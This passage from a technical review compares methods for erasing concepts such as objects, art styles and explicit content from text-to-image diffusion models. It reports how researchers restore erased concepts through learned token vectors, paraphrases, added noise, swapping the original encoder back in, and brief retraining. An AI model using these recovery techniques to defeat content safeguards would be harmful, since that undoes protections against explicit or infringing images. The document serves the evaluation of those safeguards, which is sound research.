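AdvUnlearn could erase objects and styles by retraining only the encoder's first layer, but explicit content required more layers. This fits Basu and colleagues' finding that the target's name takes effect in CLIP's first self-attention layer. However, Fuchi and Takagi found that changing only that self-attention layer had almost no effect on Snoopy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AdvUnlearn result, because AdvUnlearn also retrains the first layer's feed-forward part and makes about a hundred times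 as many updates.

The results were much weaker against a search that learns a new token vector from pictures of the target and inserts it into the prompt. The search recovered churches for 36% of prompts, parachutes for 48% and Van Gogh's style for 28%. The learned vector passes through the edited encoder, which can still produce an embedding that the generator draws as a church, even if no word in its vocabulary does. Zhang and colleagues caution that this kind of search can also teach a system objects it has never seen, so the rates are hard to interpret without comparing them to those for a generator that never learned churches.

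AdvUnlearn is slow, taking about 20 hours per concept by one measurement. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, reduced this to four minutes with a method called S-GRACE. They use 32 hard cases instead of 800, and guide the search for them with CLIP's own measure of similarity to the target. The training step then works entirely on the encoder's vectors and never runs the generator. Let $t$ and $a$ be the original encoder's vectors for the target and for a hard case, and $u$ the edited encoder's vector for the same hard case. The loss for that case is

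$$[1 + \cos(t,u)] + \alpha\,[1 - \cos(a,u)], \qquad \alpha = 1.2 .$$

The first bracket pushes the new vector away from the target, and the second keeps it near its old position so that the prompt still means something similar. Another term holds the vectors for 16 retained prompts in place. GPT-4 supplies these prompts by listing words that often appear with the target but aren't related to it.

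Without the term for retained prompts, the loss has a simple minimum. For vectors of length 1, the best $u$ points in the direction

$$\alpha a - t ,$$

which is the hard case's old vector, slightly lengthened, minus the target's. If $a$ and $t$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the new vector is nearly at right angles to the target (−0.06) and keeps a similarity of 0.55 to the hard case. But if $a$ equals $t$, the minimum is $u = t$, and nothing changes. S-GRACE therefore depends on hard cases that are related to the target without having the same vector. This may partly explain one of Yin and colleagues' results on explicit content, in which a stronger pull toward the target during the search raised the success rate of later attacks from 12.7% to 37.3%.

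Yin and colleagues compared methods on 50 ordinary prompts per object and on three kinds of prompts found by search. The table gives the percentage of pictures that still showed the object, averaged over these four tests.

| Erased object | Unedited | ESD (generator) | Receler (generator) | AdvUnlearn (encoder) | S-GRACE (encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 95.0 | 43.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
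| Parachute | 95.5 | 30.5 | 18.0 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Garbage truck | 94.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Tench | 89.0 | 18.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

S-GRACE has the best score for every object. But Receler, which leaves the encoder frozen, beats AdvUnlearn on three of the four objects. All three methods do better than ESD and, unlike ESD, train against hard cases.

None of these tests measures paraphrases directly, but Amara and colleagues tested them on AdvUnlearn. Paraphrases brought back erased concepts far more often than names did, and "kitten" survived the erasure of "cat" almost intact. The search used in training starts from the target's prompt and evidently didn't reach "kitten". If the language model removed everything related to the target from the retained prompts, as intended, those prompts can't explain why "kitten" survived.

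There is no comparable test of S-GRACE on synonyms or close relatives of the target. On general captions, erasing "church" with S-GRACE lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, from 31.34 to 30.26. The score fell less with AdvUnlearn (to 30.82) and Receler (to 30.74).

### Subtracting the concept at run time

Semantic Surgery, the method of Xiong and colleagues, leaves the weights of both networks alone and changes the embedding of each prompt as it arrives. Let $e$ be the embedding of the user's prompt, $e_c$ that of the target's name and $e_\varnothing$ that of the empty prompt. The generator receives

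$$e' = e - \hat\rho\,(e_c - e_\varnothing),$$

where $\hat\rho$ estimates how strongly the target is present in the prompt. Without this estimate, the method would subtract "cat" from every prompt, including "a red bicycle".

The estimate starts from the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the direction of the concept, and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-\beta)/\gamma}}, \qquad s = \cos(e,\; e_c - e_\varnothing), \qquad \gamma = 0.02 .$$

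The $e$ in the denominator is the mathematical constant, and the threshold $\beta$ differs between tasks. Because $\gamma$ is so small, the formula works almost like a switch. A similarity 0.06 above the threshold gives $\hat\rho = 0.95$, and one 0.06 below it gives 0.05. The system skips the subtraction when $\hat\rho$ is below 0.5, so a paraphrase whose similarity falls below the threshold passes through unchanged.

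When there are several targets, the method joins the names of those it detects into one prompt, such as "gull, sparrow", and subtracts that prompt's direction. Subtracting each name's direction separately would twice remove what gulls and sparrows have in common, and with it much of what makes any bird look like a bird.

The subtraction is applied position by position across the whole sequence of vectors, so the word "cat" in the short target prompt will seldom line up with "cat" in the user's prompt. This may matter less in CLIP than it seems, because the end marker and padding fill most positions and also carry information about the object.

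Xiong and colleagues tested the method on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for "airplane". The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an object detector found the object.

| Method | Target's name | Paraphrases of the target | Paraphrases of the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
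| Unedited | 99.1 | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| ESD-x | 22.2 | 63.2 | 85.5 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 28.2 | 85.5 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 13.8 | 79.1 |
| Receler | 2.5 | 10.0 | 81.6 |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.6 |

These are the best results on paraphrases in any of the studies discussed here, with little damage to the other classes. For "cat", the method eliminated the target from all paraphrases, while the average for the other nine classes, which include "dog", stayed at 86.0%. Erasing "automobile" lowered the others' average more, from 87.6% to 79.8%. The drop was probably in "truck", whose rate must have fallen by about 70 points if no other class was affected.

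However, a retry step also contributed to the low scores in the object tests. The system ran a detector on its first picture, and if the detector found the target, the system subtracted more strongly and drew the picture again. A different detector produced the final scores, but the system still got a second chance. The published averages don't separate the effect of the retry from that of the initial subtraction, so the 2.0% can't be credited to changing the text embedding alone.

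Xiong and colleagues added the second step because the generator can draw a target that the text no longer mentions. For instance, it may draw trees for a prompt about a road. The frozen encoder doesn't cause such pictures, and changing its output once doesn't reliably prevent them.

The method did well on artists and celebrities without the picture check. With 100 artists erased, the average CLIP similarity between the pictures and the erased artists' names fell from 29.63 to 20.75, while the score for 100 retained artists barely changed (28.90 to 28.84). Scores on general captions didn't change, presumably because those captions seldom triggered a subtraction. But the prompts named the artists and celebrities, so these tests don't show whether the estimate would detect a prompt that describes Van Gogh's style without naming him.

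### Moving an edited encoder to other systems

The main practical attraction of editing a shared encoder is that the edit can be reused. Fuchi and Takagi erased "Snoopy" from the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and loaded the encoder into version 1.4, whose images also lacked Snoopy. They did the same for the Eiffel Tower with DreamShaper, a community fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. They concluded that for any model using the edited encoder, "we can be sure that the concept is also erased". Their evidence is a few sample pictures made from prompts that name the target.

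AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE test whether erasure carries over to other generators, but only for explicit content. In both papers, researchers edited the text encoder for Stable Diffusion 1.4, loaded it into those generators and searched for prompts that brought the content back. The table gives the search's success rate in percent.

| Generator | With its own encoder | With AdvUnlearn's encoder | With S-GRACE's encoder |
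|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.7 | 16.2 | 22.7 |
| DreamShaper | 90.1 | 61.3 | 44.0 |
| Protogen | 83.1 | 43.0 | 23.2 |

The edit transfers well to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4, and less well to the community models DreamShaper and Protogen. Each edited encoder is the same file in every row, so it returns the same vectors for a given prompt. The higher rates must therefore come from how the generators respond to those vectors and from differences in the prompts that the search found for each generator. DreamShaper has had further training and may draw the target from traces in the embedding that Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not use.

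This is a problem for the claim that erasure from the encoder guarantees erasure from the model. Another problem is AdvUnlearn's result in SEE, where Saha and colleagues still found the target in 24.7% of pictures, nearly all of them generated from modified versions of its name. (According to the paper's limitations section, the study excludes fine-tuned methods, but its tables include AdvUnlearn, ESD and SPM.) One could defend the guarantee by arguing that AdvUnlearn had not erased those objects from the encoder, but the guarantee would then mean very little. Whether an embedding still counts as "a bird" depends on what the generator draws from it, so examining the encoder alone cannot establish that it has lost a concept.

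The same modularity lets anyone undo the edit by putting the public encoder back. The "own encoder" column in the table in effect shows the result. The swap can also happen by accident when a package contains only the generator. A company that runs the system on its own servers can prevent the swap, but a developer who releases the weights cannot. Semantic Surgery has the same weakness, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the subtraction.

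Systems with several encoders need an edit to each one. Yin and colleagues applied S-GRACE to only the smaller of Stable Diffusion XL's two encoders, and left open whether training both would work better. The share of 4,703 test prompts that produced explicit pictures fell from 11.3% to 5.4%. The second encoder may account for some of the remaining explicit pictures, since it still gave the generator its original vectors. In FLUX.1, an edit to CLIP would change only the summary vector and leave the full sequence from T5 the same. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that retraining the feed-forward layers could also erase concepts from T5, but they didn't test this. None of these experiments edited the large language models that newer systems such as Qwen-Image use as encoders.

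*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) offers related evidence from language models that produce text, a different kind of system from image generators. It argues that methods for erasing knowledge from these models fail partly because they leave the table of token vectors unchanged. Its method, EMBER, splits the vectors into components shared by small groups of tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtracts the components that belong to the target. It edits at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. The researchers combined EMBER with earlier methods that edit deeper layers, then briefly retrained the models on text about the target. After the earlier methods alone, one version of Llama regained an accuracy of 70% to 76% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. It regained 47% to 52% when EMBER was added to those methods, and 35% when EMBER was combined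 with the researchers' own edit to the deeper layers. This suggests that editing both the input vectors and the layers that use them can help. The counterpart in an image system would be to edit both the encoder and the generator. The replacement problem also applies to EMBER. In language models that use one table for both input and output, EMBER edits only the input copy, so someone could restore it from the output copy. EMBER's edits also cover only English tokens.

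### The same training in the encoder and in the generator

The most direct way to test the prediction is to apply one method to each network in turn. Zhang and colleagues did this for explicit content in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has an FID of 16.7 before editing.

| Method | Network trained | Search succeeds (%) | FID on general captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | generator | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |
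| AdvUnlearn | generator | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

Moving ESD to the encoder nearly defeated the search but ruined the pictures. This result has little value, because an encoder that returned the same vectors for every prompt would also block all paraphrases. The AdvUnlearn comparison is much more informative, because training the encoder cut the success rate by two thirds at about the same FID. This supports a modest version of the prediction, that the encoder can be a better place for an edit. Some of the gain may still come from the encoder representing prompts less accurately in general. The CLIP score, which measures fit to ordinary captions, was 0.290 after AdvUnlearn, against 0.311 for the unedited system and 0.302 after the original ESD.

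In tests closer to ordinary language, editing the generator works slightly better than editing the text encoder, or equally well. In SEE, RECE, which edits only the generator, did a little better than AdvUnlearn, which edits the encoder, at removing modified names and keeping other objects. In Amara and colleagues' tests, about half as many paraphrases still produced the erased concept after Receler as after AdvUnlearn, and both methods did the same damage to similar concepts. These methods differ in other ways too, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of the encoder. But if the frozen encoder were the main reason that paraphrases survive, the methods that leave it frozen should have done clearly worse.

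The survival of "kitten" after AdvUnlearn suggests a different explanation, which is that the encoder still gives each phrase its own vectors after retraining. Training changes the vectors for the prompts it covers, and it changes those for other prompts only to the extent that the encoder processes them similarly. Editing the generator has the same limitation, so paraphrases can survive an edit to either network.

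Protection against learned token vectors also seems to depend more on the training method than on which network is trained. In Yin and colleagues' comparison on explicit content, a search for such vectors succeeded in 57.8% of cases after AdvUnlearn, 59.9% after S-GRACE, 71.1% after R.A.C.E., and 5.6% after STEREO. The last two both train the generator, but R.A.C.E. trains it against hard cases, while STEREO trains it against vectors found by this same kind of search.

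A better experiment would train the encoder in one run and the generator in another, using the same hard cases, paraphrases and retained concepts, and stop both runs when they had done equal damage to pictures of tigers and lynxes. Researchers could then count the cats each system drew for "kitten", "tabby" and descriptions that neither run had used in training. If the system with the edited encoder still drew far fewer cats, the frozen encoder would be an obstacle to erasure. If the results were similar, the training prompts would matter more than which network was trained.

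## Experiments that remove the concept from the generator and leave the encoder unchanged

If a generator could no longer draw a dog, then "dog", "puppy" and "an animal that fetches sticks" would all fail to produce one, even though the frozen text encoder still returns a separate vector for each. This contradicts the prediction that the encoder has to change. One existing result supports the view that changing the generator is enough, since retraining the whole generator mostly stopped Stable Diffusion from reproducing memorized images.

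It is harder to test whether a concept has been removed than whether a single image has. Some researchers fit the edit to more prompts and check whether the concept still appears. Others test the edited generator without relying on a prompt, for example by giving it a half-finished picture or retraining it for a few minutes. The results are hard to interpret without a generator that never learned the concept for comparison. One study came close to building such a generator.

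### Erasing the target in many contexts

When ESD trains a generator on "church", the half-finished pictures may also contain trees and a road, and the loss doesn't specify which parts of the picture to change. Pham and colleagues try to solve this with a method called Diversified Unlearning, which puts the target and the anchor in the same context. The generator might learn to treat "a church beside a river" as the original treated "a building beside a river". Leaving out the noisy image and the time step, the loss is

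$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x + c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x + a)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the context, $c$ the target and $a$ the anchor. The river appears on both sides, so the loss gives the generator no reason to change it. Plain augmentation also varies the prompts for the target, but maps them all to the bare anchor, so the river disappears along with the church. A language model writes the contexts, usually 20 per concept. While CRCE varied the expressions for the target, this method keeps the name and varies the words around it.

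Pham and colleagues erased cassette players, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and French horns in a single edit, then generated pictures from 2,500 prompts. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which an image classifier failed to recognize the erased object, and the percentage in which it recognized a retained object.

| Method | Target not the first guess | Target not in the top five | Retained object is the first guess | Retained object in the top five |
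|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80.0 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 96.1 |
| ESD | 89.1 | 75.4 | 47.0 | 63.4 |
| ESD, plain augmentation | 98.7 | 95.8 | 35.0 | 48.4 |
| ESD, paired contexts | 95.4 | 82.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0 | 99.0 | 45.9 | 60.4 |
| AdvUnlearn, paired contexts | 98.8 | 97.4 | 73.2 | 91.6 |

Plain augmentation erased the most with ESD but also did the most damage. Paired contexts made ESD erase more and do less damage. The top-five figures measure erasure better, because the classifier's top prediction already missed the target in 80% of the unedited pictures.

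Paired contexts helped UCE, ACE and Bui and colleagues' Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE) less, improving erasure but harming retained objects. For AGE, the share of retained objects in the top five fell from 93.5% to 76.1%. The retained objects, which included chain saws, golf balls and tench, were also easy to distinguish from the targets. None was as close to a church as a castle is.

The object prompts name the target, as in "a cassette player on a wooden desk", so they don't test paraphrases, but they show how closely an edit follows its training prompts. When the prompt gave only the name, ordinary ESD kept the target out of the top five in 93.4% of pictures, and ESD with paired contexts did so in 69.2%. On the four kinds of longer prompt, which also described a setting, ESD with paired contexts did better, scoring between 81.0% and 88.6% compared with 64.4% to 77.4% for ordinary ESD.

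Pham and colleagues erased the video game character Mario from the generator, then tested it with a prompt that didn't name him. The prompt described a stocky plumber with a mustache, a red hat and blue overalls, and named the game's publisher and setting. A vision-language model rated how closely the pictures resembled Mario, from 0 to 100.

| Method | Name | Name, paired contexts | Description | Description, paired contexts |
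|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 | 8.4 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 0.5 | 48.5 | 59.1 |
| AP | 6.1 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| AGE | 7.4 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

Paired contexts improved results on the description for AP and AGE but worsened them for UCE, ESD and ACE. The clearest case is ESD, whose score fell almost to zero on the name but rose by more than ten points on the description. Training the generator with varied words around a name doesn't seem to help much on prompts that leave the name out.

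ACE's score of 1.4 is stronger evidence for the opposite prediction than any result from paired contexts. Pham and colleagues class ACE with the methods that train the generator's noise predictions, so the encoder still returned its old vectors for the plumber description, but the generator hardly ever drew Mario from them. The generator could still draw other cartoon characters. Ten of them, including Batman and Sonic, scored 89.2 for resemblance, compared with 94.8 after UCE and 72.2 after ESD. However, the test erased only one famous character and used essentially one description, repeated over 200 random starts. ACE did less well on the five objects, where the classifier's first guess was right only 60.5% of the time for the retained objects.

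Pham and colleagues had to change the method for UCE. Editing the matrices with whole contextual prompts often made the generator forget too much, because the encoder blends the target with its context and nothing in UCE's loss keeps the pictures realistic. They instead mixed 0.1% of a related embedding, such as that of "plumber", into the target's vector, and also protected the related concept. In a test with ten celebrities, mixing in random noise erased them as well as the related embedding did and preserved other celebrities better. The resemblance score for those other celebrities was 37.0 with noise, 24.4 with the related embedding and 31.4 with plain UCE. Any benefit from the mixture therefore doesn't seem to come from meaningful context.

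### Protecting the closest neighbors

An edit that covers every description of a beagle may also damage images of other hounds. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, try to prevent this for single dog breeds and flowers. Their method, NLCE, needs no training and leaves the encoder unchanged.

NLCE first changes how the generator takes in text. Let $P_F$ be the projection onto the target's directions in embedding space, and $P_N$ the projection onto those of its neighbors. Leaving out the weights that NLCE gives to different directions, its edit to the key and value matrices amounts to passing each text vector through

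$$P = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F .$$

This removes the part of the vector that lies along the target's directions, then restores whatever the neighbors share of that part. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and a single target direction $f$ of length 1, a vector $p$ changes by

$$-(f^{\top}p)\,(f - P_N f).$$

The second factor is the part of the target that its neighbors don't have. A paraphrase loses this part in proportion to its overlap with the target. Unlike UCE, NLCE therefore doesn't protect paraphrases just because they lie near a retained concept. In the invented example with "dog", "wolf" and "husky", the husky's share would stay at 0.60 after the editor protected the wolf. The wolf's share would be 0.70, so protection would reduce the change to the wolf but not eliminate it.

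NLCE then works on the image. At each denoising step, it makes a trial pass and selects the words whose vectors have a large component along the target's directions. It finds where in the image those words receive attention, weakens that attention, and sets the image features to zero where the attention is strongest. This part of the method runs inside the generator but still depends on the text vectors, so it does nothing if no word in the description has a large component along the target's directions.

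Shi and colleagues tested 94 dog breeds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws reliably. They erased only the Bluetick, an American coonhound, in one test and ten breeds together in another. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a breed classifier recognized the breed named in the prompt.

| Method | Bluetick erased: Bluetick | Bluetick erased: other breeds | Ten erased: those ten | Ten erased: other breeds |
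|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 12.0 | 67.1 | 24.8 | 35.6 |
| MACE | 0.0 | 45.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 56.7 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 73.3 | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| NLCE | 0.0 | 75.9 | 26.8 | 91.9 |

When only the Bluetick was erased, NLCE kept slightly more of the other breeds than RECE. Its result with ten breeds looks far better, although erasing ten breeds would be expected to do more damage than erasing one. The likely reason is that, with several targets, NLCE applies a breed's edit only if the prompt contains the breed's name or has an embedding close to it. Most prompts for other breeds therefore run through the original generator, and so would a description of a Bluetick that NLCE failed to recognize.

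*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) has the same limitation. Its method compares the prompt's embedding with stored examples of the concept and steers the generator away from the closest one if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the generator behaves as it did before the edit.

The choice of neighbors is another weak point. NLCE selects them from Wikipedia titles by embedding similarity and filters out rare and abstract terms. Its list for the alpine sea holly includes "Flor de la Mar", a Portuguese ship, and "Mount Sunflower", a hill in Kansas. Its list for the Bluetick includes "Hound" and "Scent hound", broader terms that cover the Bluetick. Protecting these terms may allow prompts that use them to still generate the erased breed.

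Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, look for neighbors in the generator's behavior instead. Their method, PARSE, puts each token in the encoder's vocabulary into a phrase such as "a photo of [token]", runs the phrase through Stable Diffusion, and records how the predicted noise differs from that for an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this difference. Tokens that change the prediction much as the target does become candidates for erasure. PARSE then drops candidates whose pictures don't consistently show the target, so that erasing "apple" doesn't also erase "fruit". This defines neighbors better than distance in the encoder does, because it depends on what the generator does with each word.

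The edit acts on the values in cross-attention. It removes the directions of the tokens to be erased, after subtracting everything those directions share with the retained tokens. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but each text vector has only 768 dimensions, so the retained tokens almost certainly span the whole space, and a literal subtraction would leave nothing to remove. A working version must summarize the retained tokens in fewer directions, much as SPEED had to shorten its list of retained concepts.

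PARSE also searches for learned vectors that bring the target back, and extends the edit to cover them. It adds only the part of a new direction that retained words don't share, and only if that part is large enough. This limits the damage to retained concepts, but it exempts paraphrases that combine them. If "horse" and "striped" account for the direction of "a striped horse", the edit doesn't cover that phrase.

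The researchers report that PARSE erases objects, styles and explicit content robustly without harming other pictures. They rank methods by a score that combines the FID with the success rate of attempts to bring the target back, but methods with similar scores can differ greatly in how well they erase. At an FID of 15, assuming natural logarithms, a method that blocks every attempt scores 0.42 and one that blocks only half scores 0.35.

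### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

A generator edited to erase dogs may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may still have the ability but not use it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases for seven erasure methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles.

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method are blunter than the other methods. The first trains the generator to make the target less likely. The second trains a copy of the generator to draw the target better, works out how the weights changed, and moves the original weights the opposite way.

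The researchers then tried to bring each concept back. They searched for a new token vector that would produce it, and they added extra noise at every denoising step to widen the range of pictures the generator could produce. They also ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps with the unedited generator and the rest with the edited one. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the target concept, and its last column gives the percentage in which the classifier recognized unrelated concepts.

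| Method | Name | Learned vector | Extra noise | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
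| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods would pass a test that used only the name, but they differ clearly on the other tests. With UCE, ESD-x and RECE, which change only how the generator takes in text, more than half of the learned vectors brought the target back. After gradient ascent, almost nothing did. The unedited generator finished 78.0% of the pictures with the target recognizable, so a rate of 3.2% after ten steps is a large drop.

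The gradient ascent result is therefore good evidence that editing the generator alone can make a concept very hard to reach. But after gradient ascent, the classifier recognized unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of pictures, compared with 75.0% after UCE. The methods in the table that best resist recovery also do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

Gradient ascent could also push the recovery rate below that of a generator never trained on the target, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent. Training against pictures of spaniels may cause a generator to spoil a half-finished spaniel, while a generator never trained on spaniels might complete it fairly well from what it learned about other dogs.

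Lu and colleagues ran the noise test several times per picture and kept the result that CLIP rated closest to the target, so some of the rise from 4.4% to 21.9% for UCE may come from choosing the best of several attempts. Comparing this result with the best of the same number of ordinary pictures would show how much the noise adds.

The researchers also hid part of a picture and had the edited generators fill it in. The classifier found the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the pictures, depending on the method, compared with 77.7% for the unedited generator. The rates differed little between methods because the classifier judged the whole picture, and part of the target was visible from the start. The examples are more informative. The task-vector method had resisted learned vectors well, but its generator still filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

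Pham and colleagues suggest that paired contexts make an edit destroy a concept rather than avoid it. When they applied the noise test to their five-object edits, adding paired contexts raised the share of pictures without the target in the top five from 44.4% to 58.4% for ESD but lowered it from 64.8% to 62.0% for AP. These results support the suggestion only weakly, especially since ESD with paired contexts had already erased more before the test.

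### Bringing a concept back by retraining

Liu and Zhang (2025) argue in *Erased or Dormant?* that if a few minutes of training restore an erased concept, the edit had only suppressed it. They erased ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then retrained the generators in two ways. Reverse guidance runs ESD's training in the opposite direction for about 200 steps. DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator new subjects, trains the generator for 500 steps on a small set of pictures of the target. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the objects.

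| Erasure method | Unedited | After erasure | After reverse guidance | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

(The paper's text gives 59.03% for UCE after reverse guidance, but the figures for the ten objects average 48.8%.)

The recovery after ESD looks complete, but it may have come from outside the erased generator. To restore "church", reverse guidance trains the generator to predict

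$$\epsilon(b) + \gamma\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)] ,$$

where $c$ is "a photo of a church", $b$ is a broader prompt such as "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Everything depends on which generator computes these predictions. Liu and Zhang's formula uses the symbol for the original weights, while their discussion of the results refers to signals within the erased models.

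ESD's loss suggests that the original generator supplied the difference in the square brackets. At its usual setting, ESD trains a generator to reverse this difference, so if the erased generator had supplied it, adding it would have pushed the pictures even further from a church. If the original generator supplied it, the erased one was learning churches from a model that could still generate them, and its success would not show that it had retained any knowledge of churches.

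DreamBooth also supplies pictures of the concept the edit was supposed to remove, and some of the results look more like new learning than recovery. After UCE, the classifier still recognized golf balls in 68.5% of pictures, and DreamBooth lowered this to 15.0%. For Caravaggio's style after ESD, DreamBooth raised the CLIP similarity to 0.971, although the unedited generator had scored only 0.226. If DreamBooth only uncovered old knowledge, there would be no obvious reason for its score to be so much higher than the unedited generator's.

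The experiment shows that undoing erasure takes only minutes on one consumer graphics card: restoring cassette players took about four with DreamBooth and six with reverse guidance. Anyone who can download the weights and has some pictures of the target can probably do the same. To tell whether the generator still had the knowledge after erasure, one would need to know how quickly a generator that has never seen cassette players learns them.

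### A generator that had never seen a painting

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) came close to making this comparison for art styles. They trained a generator with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from scratch on 9.11 million photographs with machine-written captions. To keep art out, they removed 4.7% of the original collection because of words in the captions and another 16.7% because the pictures scored too high on CLIP similarity to art-related terms. They also trained a new autoencoder on the filtered pictures, so that no part of the image side had learned from paintings.

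In a hand-checked sample of 10,000 pictures, the filter reduced the number showing any kind of artwork from 315 to about 70, and the number of paintings from 36 to zero. If the sample is representative, the full collection still contains about 65,000 pictures with some art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations.

Ren and colleagues used BERT, a Google language model trained only on text, as the text encoder. They avoided CLIP because its training on images may have given it visual knowledge of art. BERT's training text may mention Van Gogh, but its training never paired his name with images of paintings. This suited their aim of finding out whether a generator must be trained on art before it can learn a style. However, it leaves part of the frozen-encoder question untested, because CLIP places a painter's name near the captions of similar pictures, and a generator might use that information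 to approximate the style. BERT is a closer match for systems that use T5, which was also trained only on text.

Ren and colleagues trained the generator to reproduce the styles of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings for each and training only small added matrices. The retrained generator scored 0.34 on a measure of style similarity, while the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.22 when the prompt named the artist. In a direct comparison, people judged the retrained generator's pictures closer to the artist's work 76.2% of the time.

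These results greatly weaken the argument from reversibility, at least for styles. A generator can learn to imitate a painter from about 20 pictures even without earlier training on paintings. The return of Van Gogh's style after DreamBooth therefore doesn't show that the style had survived the edit. Speed might still distinguish a style that survived from one learned from scratch, if a generator with the style erased relearned it from fewer pictures or in fewer steps than a generator trained only on photographs.

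Another comparison fits the opposite prediction better. StyleAligned, a method that shares attention between pictures to give them a common style, scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on the generator trained on photographs. Supplying style information seems to achieve much less when the generator hasn't been trained on paintings. The lower score isn't negligible, though, since Stable Diffusion scored the same when given an artist's name.

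A more direct test would prompt the unmodified photograph-only generator with painters' names and descriptions of their styles. Repeating the training with CLIP as the frozen encoder would then show how much visual information the encoder alone can supply. The original training took 11,432 GPU hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so repeating it would be expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it.

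### Erasure in FLUX

FLUX updates the text vectors from block to block, so it has no single entry point for text that an editing method could rewrite. Fan and colleagues therefore train the generator, using a method called EraseAnything++. They adapt ESD's loss and add two terms, one that acts on the attention maps and one that penalizes the generator for confusing the target with unrelated concepts. The training modifies the generator through the small matrices that LoRA adds.

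EraseAnything++ also controls how much harm each training step may do. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the loss for erasure and $g_p$ the gradient of the loss for retained concepts. Each step moves the weights against the direction

$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{-g_e^{\top}g_p - \varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right).$$

If the two gradients don't conflict by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the method follows $g_e$. Otherwise it adds enough of $g_p$ to bring the expected harm down to $\varepsilon$. If the tolerance is zero and the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, $d$ is zero and erasure stops. Similarly, protecting a retained concept in UCE can also protect a paraphrase. Here, too, the limit on harm covers only the concepts the editor lists, and it is approximate because it assumes small training steps.

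Computing both gradients separately would double the computation needed for training, so Fan and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one pass. Their use of LoRA may matter more for deep removal than this approximation does. When Kowalczuk and colleagues tried to remove memorized images from Stable Diffusion, LoRA failed and retraining every weight mostly worked. This result is a reason to run the same comparison on concepts in FLUX, though LoRA might not fail there.

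The synonym and description tests discussed earlier don't establish how well erasure in FLUX works on paraphrased prompts, because they used Stable Diffusion or, in the case of OPSD-Erase, erased only unsafe content. A test on an everyday concept such as "dog" would first have to measure how often unedited FLUX draws a dog from each description, since T5 may represent the meaning of descriptions that CLIP doesn't.

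It would also need a way to choose close neighbors of the target. Distances between T5's embeddings are a doubtful guide, so PARSE's approach of comparing words by their effect on the predicted noise might work better. The comparison would have to include whole descriptions as well as single tokens, because the phrases most likely to still produce a dog after an edit may contain no word that produces one by itself.
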